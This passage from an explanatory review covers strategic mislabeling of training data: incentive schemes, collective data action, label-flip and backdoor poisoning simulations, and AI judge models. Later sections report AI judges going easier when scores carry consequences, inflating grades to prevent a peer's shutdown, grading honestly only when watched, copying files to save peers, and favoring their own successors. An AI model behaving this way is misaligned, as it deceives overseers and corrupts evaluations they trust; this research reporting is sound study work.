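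That condition makes peer prediction weaker than a strategyproof rule, under which honesty is best whatever others do. Lehmann points out that these schemes also assume people care only about the reward and not about what happens to their answers. This second assumption is more damaging here because objectors do care how their answers are used. In the example, a false label on a hateful post costs the labeler 3.3 cents, so an objector who would pay more than that to weaken the filter will still lie.

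Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, calculated how large the bonus must be when people gain from the combined result. In their model, customers report whether a web service was slow, and each receives a refund equal to an amount $R$ times the share who say it was. The scale of the bonus, $\alpha$, must satisfy

$$\alpha > \frac{R}{n\,\delta}$$

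Here $n$ is the number of customers, and $\delta$ measures how strongly a customer's own experience predicts other people's. With a maximum refund of \$100 and 50 customers, one false complaint earns the liar an extra \$2. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the bonus scale must be above \$10.

The required bonus falls as more people report, because each report has less effect on the result. This suggests that a small bonus might be enough for an isolated objector who cares only about consequences, but it might not sway someone who thinks it is wrong to help build the system at all. The requester knows the size of a refund but not how much a labeler would pay to see a filter fail.

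### Shading answers and lying together

Labelers who answer on a scale can shade an answer slightly, which yes-or-no questions don't allow. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies experts who estimate a probability and have a personal interest in the decision based on it. For example, a climate scientist who owns property near a planned flood barrier might understate the risk of a storm. The requester later learns whether the storm came and can pay for accuracy, which most requesters of labels can't do.

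Even so, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. The smallest distortion that the requester can guarantee is proportional to the experts' stakes and inversely proportional to the budget, so doubling the budget halves it. This is probably because a very small exaggeration barely reduces the expert's accuracy payments but still moves the decision. If the same holds for labels, bonuses should be less effective at preventing slightly lenient ratings on a 0 to 100 harm scale than at preventing reversed yes-or-no labels.

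Coordinated labelers pose a harder problem. In the model by Goel and colleagues, if every customer reports slow service, all their reports match and everyone receives the full refund. This pays more than honesty, and the platform cannot make honesty pay more without spending more than the refunds would have cost. A minority of honest customers can break up the agreement if the bonus is high enough, even when nobody knows who they are. But the model covers only people who all gain from the same lie, while real labelers may include both opponents and supporters of a filter.

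People may coordinate even when they have no stake in the result. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon settled on false answers that paid more. Workers paid a flat rate were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so the result may not carry over to ordinary labeling. After reviewing more than 25 such schemes, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

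Theorists have fixed some of these weaknesses. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) presents a modified scheme for yes-or-no signals in which honesty generally pays more than any other stable pattern of answers. Other schemes compare labelers' answers across many tasks. But their guarantees assume that a person follows the same strategy on every task, as Zhang and Schoenebeck point out in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*. Ben violates this assumption because he is honest about 70 posts and lies about the other 30.

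Occasional checks against known answers avoid some of these difficulties. In the models analyzed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), a scheme that pays only for accuracy on checked items needs fewer checks than one that adds peer prediction. Paying only for accuracy gives each person a reason to be accurate regardless of what the others do, because agreeing with them on a wrong answer earns nothing when the item is checked.

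### How a group's share of the data sets its influence

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how much a coordinated group, such as gig workers or platform users, can change a system by altering the data its members contribute. In their model, the group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data. One person's share of a large dataset is so small that acting alone has almost no lasting effect.

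A small group can succeed if it uses a pattern that is rare in everyone else's data. Suppose members add an unusual mark to their files and give those files the label they want the system to associate with the mark. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the group's success rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. The quantity $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data link the mark to some other label. If $\Delta$ is 1 and the mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary data, about 1% of the dataset is enough for a 90% success rate. If the mark appears in 5% of ordinary data, the same guarantee requires 33%.

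Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each resume with skills. The group inserted a rare dash character every 20 words and changed the skill label. Altering fewer than 125 resumes, less than 0.5% of the dataset, gave the group consistent control over the model's output on resumes with that character. When members could change only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the target label, and they could not reliably control the model's first choice.

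Labelers, by contrast, can change the label but usually not the post. A simple calculation shows why that is harder. Suppose a filter learns the majority label for each type of post, and objectors always click "not hateful".

| Honest labels that say "hateful" | Share of labels objectors need to reverse the result |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 95% | 47% |

A small group could therefore change how the filter treats disputed posts, but it would need to supply almost half the labels to protect posts that nearly everyone finds hateful. Careless labeling may help such a group. When Hardt and colleagues randomized some of the labels in the resume data, the group that could change only text needed fewer members.

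One strategy they analyze changes only the labels. Members label each item as if some feature, such as a slur, were missing, so that the classifier learns to ignore it. To do this well, they need to know how people would label the items without that feature. A single member cannot estimate this from a few posts, but a group can pool what its members have seen.

The group also has to persuade people to join. If joining costs $c$ and outsiders enjoy a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit $S(\alpha)$, a self-interested person joins only when

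$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders receive half the benefit, the group must already achieve a success level of 0.4. If outsiders receive 90%, the required level is 2, which is impossible when success cannot exceed 1. A weakened hate speech filter would affect everyone who uses the platform, whether or not they helped weaken it. Objectors would therefore need a motive besides personal gain, such as solidarity or conscience.

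### The informed strategist and the ordinary labeler

The strategic labeler in these models knows what the system is for and how it will use the labels. The interviews showed that many real labelers don't know the purpose, so they may have no result to aim for. They also rarely know how the requester combines labels or what other labelers have answered.

This ignorance matters more for some lies than for others. In the five-score example, the labeler at 5 cannot tell whether to exaggerate upward or downward. If that labeler wrongly expects the others to be lenient and reports 10, the mean rises to 6, away from the 5 they want. Pretending to dislike detail to get a more cautious chatbot takes even more knowledge. But someone who wants a filter to remove as little as possible only has to click "not hateful". Meir and colleagues similarly point out that people who do not fully understand the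 algorithm may still try to bias it, and may contaminate the data even if their strategy serves them badly.

Ordinary labelers also see only a small part of the data. Someone who supplied 2,000 labels to Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter audit would account for about 0.12% of its 1.62 million. They would have more influence on individual tweets, because one objector among three labelers can change the outcome of many majority votes, as in the earlier example. An objector could protect particular posts from a "hateful" label while barely affecting the finished filter.

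In most of these models, lying also has no downside for the labeler unless the requester pays for honesty, but a real labeler who lies may lose an account or a job. That risk could easily outweigh the small effect one person acting alone would have on the system. Those who mislabel anyway may be overestimating their influence, or may not want to contribute correct labels to a system they oppose.

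A strategyproof rule can influence labelers' choices only if they know about it and believe it. Suppose a requester switches from the mean to the median without telling anyone. The first labeler, still expecting an average, reports 0 instead of 2. The combined score doesn't change, because the median is still 5. But the false 0 stays in the dataset and could mislead anyone who later uses the individual scores to study disagreement.

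## Simulations of deliberately wrong labels

Researchers simulate sabotage by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset. They then train a model on the altered data and compare it with a model trained on the original to measure the damage. These simulations estimate what a given share of false labels would do, but not how many labels in a real dataset are false.

### Three votes on a hateful post

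Simple arithmetic shows how many false labels get past a majority vote. Suppose three labelers vote on a post that violates the guideline. Honest labelers flag such posts 90% of the time, objectors never flag them, and the requester draws each labeler independently from a large pool. If a share $q$ of the pool objects, the chance that any one labeler flags the post is $p = 0.9(1-q)$. The majority misses the violation when no more than one labeler flags it:

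$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2$$

| Objectors in the pool | Chance that one labeler flags the post | Violations the majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 81% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 63% | 30.9% |

With 20% objectors, for example, $p$ is 0.72, and the formula gives $0.28^3 + 3 \times 0.72 \times 0.28^2 = 0.191$. Objectors outnumber honest labelers on only about 10% of posts. Most of the other misses come from posts with a single objector, where both honest labelers have to spot the violation and at least one overlooks it 19% of the time.

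If the same 20% of labelers were careless and clicked at random, the majority vote would miss fewer violations (8.6%), but it would also flag more harmless posts. Adding votes reduces the misses caused by objectors as long as most labelers still flag the violating post. With five votes per post and 20% objectors, the majority misses 13.8% of violations.

The calculation assumes that one objector on a post does not make a second more likely. If the requester spread the objectors so that no post had more than one, a three-person majority would miss 12.5% of violations instead of 19.1%. If objectors always worked in pairs, it would miss 32%. Real assignments may not be independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that labelers often work in clusters for the same vendor and in the same region. An objection that spreads through one office,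 as at DataWorks, could reach several people who label the same items.

### Robots trained on reversed preferences

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) names labelers' agendas as one reason preference data can be false. It gives the example of labelers who mark hate speech as desirable so that a moderation system learns to let it through.

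Their main experiments used three simulated robots because the simulator can score every movement, which gives each comparison a correct answer. A computer compared pairs of movements, and the researchers corrupted its choices in three ways. In the "stochastic" version, errors were most common when two movements were almost equally good. In the "myopic" version, the simulated labeler gave too much weight to the end of each movement. In the "irrational" version, the labeler chose the worse movement when one was much better than the other. This version is the closest to strategic mislabeling, although the researchers meant it to represent extreme human error.

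The R³M method gives each comparison its own correction term. Normally, a reward model changes a lot to fit a label that strongly contradicts its prediction. R³M can instead treat the label as faulty, but a penalty for doing so stops it from treating every label this way.

In effect, the penalty caps the influence that one comparison can have on the model. In the Bradley–Terry model, this influence equals the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice. If the model scores the movement labeled as preferred two points lower than the other, the influence is 0.88. With the penalty set to 0.3, R³M limits it to 0.3.

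The table shows results for two of the robots when the labeler reversed the clearest comparisons. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the simulator's own scores.

| Comparisons reversed | Cheetah, standard training | Cheetah, R³M | Ant, standard training | Ant, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

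Both robots performed fairly well when an eighth of the comparisons were false but failed when a quarter were. R³M usually helped, but not enough to prevent these failures. The third robot, a one-legged hopper, performed badly at all three levels.

Bukharin and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that R³M can recover the correct scores if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed share of objectors would not meet that condition, because doubling the dataset would also double the number of false labels they supply.

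The researchers then tried R³M on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. At first they added no false labels. Another AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. In dialogue, it chose the trained model's answers 59.9% of the time with ordinary DPO and 64.1% with R³M. For summaries, the figures were 57.7% and 62.1%.

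R³M treated 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons as faulty. Those labels could be mistakes or unusual opinions, and nothing in the experiment suggests sabotage. When the researchers reversed more labels at random, R³M still did better than ordinary DPO. They did not simulate labelers with an agenda, such as a group who all reverse comparisons about one subject.

### Random swaps in chatbot data

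In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons between chatbot answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen 10% to 50% of the comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the resulting data.

Wu measured the margin, or how much higher a model scores the preferred answer on average. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were false for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, or the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

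The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which gives A a lead of 1.39 points. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A wins only 62% of the comparisons, and its lead shrinks to 0.49. But A still comes first, so accuracy does not change.

The drop in accuracy also understates how many choices changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the original model on about 11% of the test comparisons. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

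To see whether the damage would affect users, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each corrupted reward model pick the best. Wu then graded those picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of false labels rose. At 50%, they were no better than random, as one would expect when the labels carry no information. Yet every corrupted model scored its own picks higher when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would see an improvement.

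*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline in accuracy under random errors. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% random labels and 75.7% with 50%. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning questions.

Which labels are false may matter as much as how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of its choices. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. This suggests that bias in close cases, where a labeler can be quietly lenient, could do considerable harm. But Wu reversed all of the closest comparisons, while a lenient labeler would reverse only some of them.

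The result is also surprising because people's labels for close cases should carry little information. A choice with a small margin in a model may not have seemed close to a person. Bukharin and colleagues' robots failed when the labels for the clearest quarter of comparisons were reversed. The researchers did not test reversing the closest quarter instead, so their results do not show which is worse.

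### When the errors lean one way

Randomly swapping labels moves every comparison closer to an even split, whereas a consistent bias favors one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about labelers under stress, but their arithmetic applies equally to objectors. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from labelers who are 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the cautious answer. Overall support for that answer then rises by 3 percentage points. If the labels would otherwise have split evenly, the cautious answer now wins 53% of the time, a lead of 0.12 in log-odds.

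Such a small lead can grow when developers train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In an idealized version of this training, a lead of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of an answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so an answer that the chatbot would have chosen half the time becomes its choice 77% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on $\beta$.

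Labelers' bias need not favor the same side of every argument. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes labelers who prefer answers that agree with the user. Their labels may support both sides of a political issue equally often, so a count of conclusions would show no bias, but a reward model can still learn to reward agreement. Similarly, labelers who distrust a chatbot might favor vague answers on every subject, and a check for political balance would not detect this.

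Simulations give different results on how much systematic bias in labels matters, partly because they measure different things. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, systematically shifted labels left average accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the original 84.3%. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports more damage from systematic bias than from random noise. Its biased labelers either rated answers up to 2 points too high or too low on a 10-point scale, or avoided extreme scores. The system explained less than 40% of the variation in the ratings when half the labelers were biased, but more than 50% when 30% of labelers added random noise.

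RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two answers in the right order, and a uniform shift can leave that order unchanged. The second measure also depends on the scores themselves. These matter for a hate speech filter that removes posts above a fixed threshold, because a model could rank posts correctly and still score nearly all of them too low to remove. Balagopalan and colleagues found that changing the question reduced accuracy as much as 20 to 40% label noise did, which also suggests that a bias shared by labelers can be harmful.

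When violations are rare, missing many more of them barely lowers overall accuracy. In the majority-vote example, making 20% of the labelers objectors raised the share of missed violations from 2.8% to 19.1%. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, those extra misses reduce overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. The requester could detect them by counting missed violations separately, but would need trustworthy labels for comparison.

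### Errors confined to one topic

Suppose 2% of the posts in a test concern immigration, and objectors have lowered the filter's accuracy on those posts from 90% to 40%. If accuracy on everything else remains 90%, average accuracy falls only to 89%. On a test of 1,000 posts, chance alone could easily produce a change of that size.

A small number of false labels also has more effect when they are all on one topic. If a fifth of the labelers object and lie only about immigration, they corrupt 0.4% of the dataset but 20% of the immigration labels used to train the filter.

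In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied errors confined to prompts containing a marker phrase, rather than to prompts on a particular topic. They corrupted 3% or 5% of the comparisons in two preference datasets and trained 22 language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

One set of tests aimed to make models mention a certain company or political subject whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point in the most resistant model to about 82 points in the most vulnerable. On prompts without the phrase, the models' behavior usually changed by less than 2%, so a test that left it out would have found little wrong. Vulnerability tended to rise with size in one family of models but fell in another, so larger models were not consistently safer.

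A topic is harder to learn than a fixed phrase because people can discuss it in many ways. The marker phrase appeared only in corrupted data, but honest labelers would also judge posts on the topic, and their labels would counteract some of the false ones. Labelers who mislabel by topic might therefore have to corrupt a larger share of the labels to have the same effect.

*SAFER* (2025) describes two studies that found effects from even smaller shares of altered data. In one, corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful hidden behavior. In the other, researchers manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a simulated labeler reversed preferences so that the model gave longer answers. The attack left the model's behavior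 on other prompts largely unchanged.

### Defenses and their costs

Training methods designed for random errors may not help against concentrated ones. Fu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with rDPO, a version designed for noisy labels, on a model with 7 billion parameters. They corrupted the data so that the model would become less helpful or less harmless when the marker phrase appeared. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO. Another method, IPO, did somewhat better at 22.7 points, perhaps because it is less prone to overfitting individual comparisons.

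In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) removed the comparisons that would do the most harm if their labels were false, without trying to identify which labels were false. In the simple models they studied, that harm depends on how different the two answers are, so a requester can calculate it before training. They reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how much the trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the original data.

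When the false labels were all on the comparisons with the greatest potential for harm, removing those comparisons cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. The benefit was much smaller when the simulated attacker chose labels to steer the model toward a particular behavior. With an extra penalty to keep the model near its starting point, removing the comparisons cut the difference from 0.130 to 0.118.

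This defense discards 48,000 comparisons, possibly including many honest ones. The requester must also set an upper limit on the number of false labels in advance. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the requester discards more good data than necessary. In further tests with smaller shares of false labels, the defense sometimes did more harm than the labels did. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% share as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

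Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the estimated chance of a reversed label vary between comparisons. This fits objectors better than a single error rate does, since they may label most subjects honestly. But if many labelers favor the same side on one topic, the method would need other evidence to distinguish false labels from sincere disagreement.

### How realistic the simulated saboteurs are

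The experiments set a share of false labels but don't cover how many people it would take to produce them. Swapping 10% of the labels in Wu's dataset means about 16,000 false answers. If each comparison took a minute, one person who lied every time would need nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Halving the smaller model's margin would take the same person about 11 weeks. The largest shares would therefore require either a group of objectors or one who does an unusually large part of the work.

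Smaller datasets are more exposed to a single objector. The same four people labeled everything in VariErr NLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, so one objector would have supplied a quarter of the labels. A company that commissions a few thousand specialized labels from a small team of experts could face a similar risk.

Reversing 0.3% of Wu's dataset would take only about eight hours. But the study that found an effect with so few labels chose them for their likely influence on the model. Most labelers take whatever comes next in the queue and cannot see the finished dataset, whereas simulated attackers often can. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call a labeler who can change only the preference label "arguably the most realistic scenario", but their attacker has access to the whole labeled dataset.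 *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the environment in which the system learns.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, calls the attacker's access to the labeling workforce a premise, "not a verifiable fact". A real labeler who objects already has that access, but usually lacks the technical knowledge that these studies assume attackers have.

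Collecting several labels for each comparison offers some protection against false labels, which many simulations leave out. If 10% of labelers reverse every preference and the rest are always right, 10% of the data is false with one label per comparison, but only 2.8% is false with a majority vote among three labelers. To make 16% of the final labels false, the share that halved the smaller model's margin, about a quarter of the labelers would have to reverse every preference. The protection would be weaker in practice because real labelers often disagree about chatbot answers. Requesters who want to cover as many prompts as possible may also collect only one label per comparison.

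Labelers can write prompts in some projects but not in others. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *BADJUDGE* that labelers for the Anthropic dataset wrote the instructions to the chatbots as well as rating the answers. Such a labeler could insert a marker phrase, though Tong and colleagues assume that labelers could not choose which of their items the developer used for training. Someone who labels posts for a hate speech filter normally cannot change the posts, but could still mislabel only those about a particular topic. PoisonBench does not show how well that would work, because its attacks changed the prompts as well as the preference data.

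## AI models as labelers

A single person rarely labels enough of a large dataset to change the finished system much. A judge model, which is an AI model that rates or labels other models' output, can label all of it, and having the same judge vote several times would do little to cancel its bias. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes judge models as the backbone of automated evaluation, including safety tests and public rankings. Judge models also help make training data. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company's model, Claude, uses a long document about how it should behave to create many kinds of training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that the company uses the same document to rank responses.

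It is unclear whether a model can disapprove of a task as a person can. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". A requester can leave that question open and observe whether the model declines the task, states an objection, or rates the same answer differently when told what the rating is for. Researchers can test this more easily with models than with people, because a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last one.

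### The same answers with different consequences

Gupta and colleagues collected a fixed set of 1,520 chatbot answers. Each of three judge models then labeled every answer "safe" or "unsafe" four times, with different background information each time, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

The first time, the background said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three times, the researchers added a short note about what the scores would lead to. One note said that models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining. Another said that they would be permanently decommissioned. The last said that models with consistently high scores would be "deployed to millions of users".

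The answers responded to prompts from three public test sets. HarmBench and WildGuard mostly test how chatbots handle harmful requests, while MT-Bench contains ordinary questions. For each set, the researchers gathered acceptable, overtly harmful and borderline answers, as well as refusals. One borderline answer presented dangerous reactions between household chemicals as general knowledge and left out the safety advice.

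The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows how many of the 150 borderline HarmBench answers they flagged as unsafe.

| Judge | No stated consequence | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to removal | High scores lead to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
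| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All nine figures with a stated consequence are lower than the same judge's baseline. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means it let through about 15 more borderline answers. Across all four kinds of HarmBench answer, the judges gave fewer unsafe verdicts in 30 of 36 comparisons, more in three and the same number in the other three.

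### How strong the evidence for leniency is

The pattern nearly disappears on WildGuard, where unsafe verdicts fell in 16 of 36 comparisons, rose in 13 and stayed the same in seven. The average drop on borderline answers was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 on HarmBench. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two test sets, depending on the judge and the consequence, but the averages calculated from their detailed results are 0.3 to 2.6 points.

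Their main significance test overstates how consistent the leniency was. It counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those in which nothing changed. The detailed results show 46 decreases, 10 ties and 16 increases, so the count should be 56 even with the ties included.

Decreases still outnumber increases by almost three to one, which would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But for each judge, all three notes are compared with the same baseline, its verdicts when no consequence was stated. A judge that happened to be unusually strict in the baseline round would look lenient in the other three. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a setting that adds randomness to its output. Running the baseline twice would have shown how often its verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

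Fewer verdicts of "unsafe" can also be an improvement. Qwen flagged 10.0% of the acceptable HarmBench answers when the prompt mentioned no consequence and 7.3% with each of the three notes, so it raised fewer false alarms. The researchers thought a cautious judge should flag the borderline answers, but they also call those answers ambiguous, so it is hard to say how many of the changed verdicts were wrong.

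The overtly harmful answers are a clearer test, and the results were mixed. On HarmBench, Qwen flagged 96.0% of them at baseline and 92.0% when the scores would lead to removal or deployment. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 86.7% at baseline, 82.0% under the threat of retraining, and 89.3% under the threat of removal.

The judges sometimes became harsher on MT-Bench too. DeepSeek-V3 labeled 55.0% of refusals there unsafe at baseline and 66.3% when low scores would lead to removal. It became more lenient on the borderline answers in the same test set, labeling 73.8% unsafe at baseline and 61.3% under the promise of deployment. That 12.5-point drop is larger than the one the researchers highlight, although "unsafe" is an odd label for a flawed answer to an ordinary question.

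Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They report finding none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. However, they searched only for certain words and phrases, so they could have missed a paraphrase. The complete lack of matches also suggests that the search may not have worked as intended, because the list included "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use when discussing a harmful answer about, say, drug production. The detailed results cover only about 3,460 of those judgments, because most of DeepSeek-R1's MT-Bench verdicts are missing.

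All three judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gupta and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models or specialized safety classifiers, which could be more or less sensitive to such notes.

### Loyalty, objection or sensitivity to wording

The abstract of *Context Over Content* mentions the largest HarmBench shift alongside retraining and decommissioning, but the shift occurred when the judges read in a note that high scores would lead to deployment. That note did not threaten any model. Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make the judges stricter, since a mistake could expose millions of users to an unsafe model.

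On borderline HarmBench answers, the threat of permanent removal had the smallest average effect, at 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 for retraining and 7.0 for deployment. This is some evidence against the explanation that judges were lenient to help the rated model get deployed, because a judge trying to protect another model should be most lenient when the alternative is permanent removal. However, the removal note also called the evaluation "a critical safety audit", which may have encouraged the judges to be strict.

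Objection to the stated purpose fits the results even less well. A judge that opposed shutting models down would have a reason to be lenient when low scores led to removal, but not when high scores led to deployment. If the judge instead opposed releasing unsafe models, it should have flagged more answers in the deployment condition.

The judges may have been sensitive to the wording. All three notes announced important context and stressed the evaluation, while the baseline had no note. Any extra text might have changed some close verdicts, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant note of similar length. They suggest that training for human approval may have made the models agreeable whenever an evaluation seems important. The models may also have learned from human writing to rate more leniently when a rating has consequences, as people often do. These explanations fit the similar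 results for threats and rewards better than loyalty or objection does.

Reversing one of the consequences would be a good way to tell whether a judge is protecting the rated model or softening under any pressure. If *high* scores led to removal, a protective judge should flag more answers, while one that softens under any pressure should still flag fewer. Researchers could also ask the judge in a separate conversation whether it approves of retraining or removing unsafe models, then see whether its answer predicts its ratings.

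### Grades that would shut down a colleague

Other experiments give the judge a relationship with the model it is grading. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes raised another model's grade to prevent its shutdown, without being asked to protect it. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the tasks. In one, the judge reviews a year of financial results that another AI agent is responsible for. The results show steady losses, so the company's guidelines call for a C, which would trigger the agent's shutdown. In another, the judge scores 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers designed to fall below the passing mark.

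The judge can also be given information about how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The replication found that the five models it tested favored the other agent in their evaluations, more so when the past relationship was good. Because this preference grew with trust, it is harder to dismiss as a reaction to any added text. Gupta and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had no information about the model they were rating.

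However, the models do not seem to be acting out of loyalty to other AIs. The replication also replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. In the four models tested this way, misbehavior did not differ significantly between the two versions. The samples were too small to rule out modest differences, but a general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain the misbehavior in both versions, and either motive could make the grades inaccurate.

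Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some judges in the original study appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Such a judge could pass a supervised trial and still produce biased labels in ordinary use.

The replication gives reasons for caution about the exact rates. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they repeated their own test of that model with the same setup, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. GPT-4.1 mini did much of the scoring in these experiments, so the evidence that AI judges make mistakes depends partly on an AI judge's scores. The replicators checked a random sample of 50 transcripts by hand.

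They also looked at the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. In 99% of the transcripts with misbehavior, the reasoning contained both an acknowledgment of a conflict with the instructions and a justification for ignoring them. Gupta and colleagues found neither in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but the tasks were very different. The Kimi examples come mainly from tests in which the model could copy another model's files to save them from deletion, which takes several deliberate steps, whereas giving a lenient verdict takes one word.

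Further training may change the form of this behavior without reducing it much. The replicators tested three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, and added up its rates for four kinds of misbehavior. The totals were 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Between the first and last stages, copying files without authorization fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while grading honestly only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only for copied files would have thought the model had improved a lot. Larger models may not follow the same pattern.

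### Favoring a model's own maker or style

A judge can favor certain models without trying to protect them. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) showed models real benchmark results for themselves and a possible replacement, then asked whether they should be replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time despite its stronger results. GPT-5.1 similarly favored GPT-5.2 over other companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower reported scores.

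The researchers could not tell whether the favoritism came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had learned about product families. The favoritism also differs from the protective grading in Potter and colleagues' tests, because the model is choosing its own replacement rather than saving another model.

A judge might also prefer answers that resemble its own writing, even if it is not told who wrote them. That preference would exist whatever the rating was for, so it cannot explain why Gupta and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts on identical answers. It could still affect their baselines. On HarmBench, Qwen flagged 10.0% of the acceptable answers, which it had written itself, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged 14.0%, a difference of six answers. Both judges flagged 38.7% of the borderline answers, which another model had written. Qwen's lower rate on the acceptable answers might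 reflect a slight preference for its own style, or it may just have written answers that met its own standard of safety.

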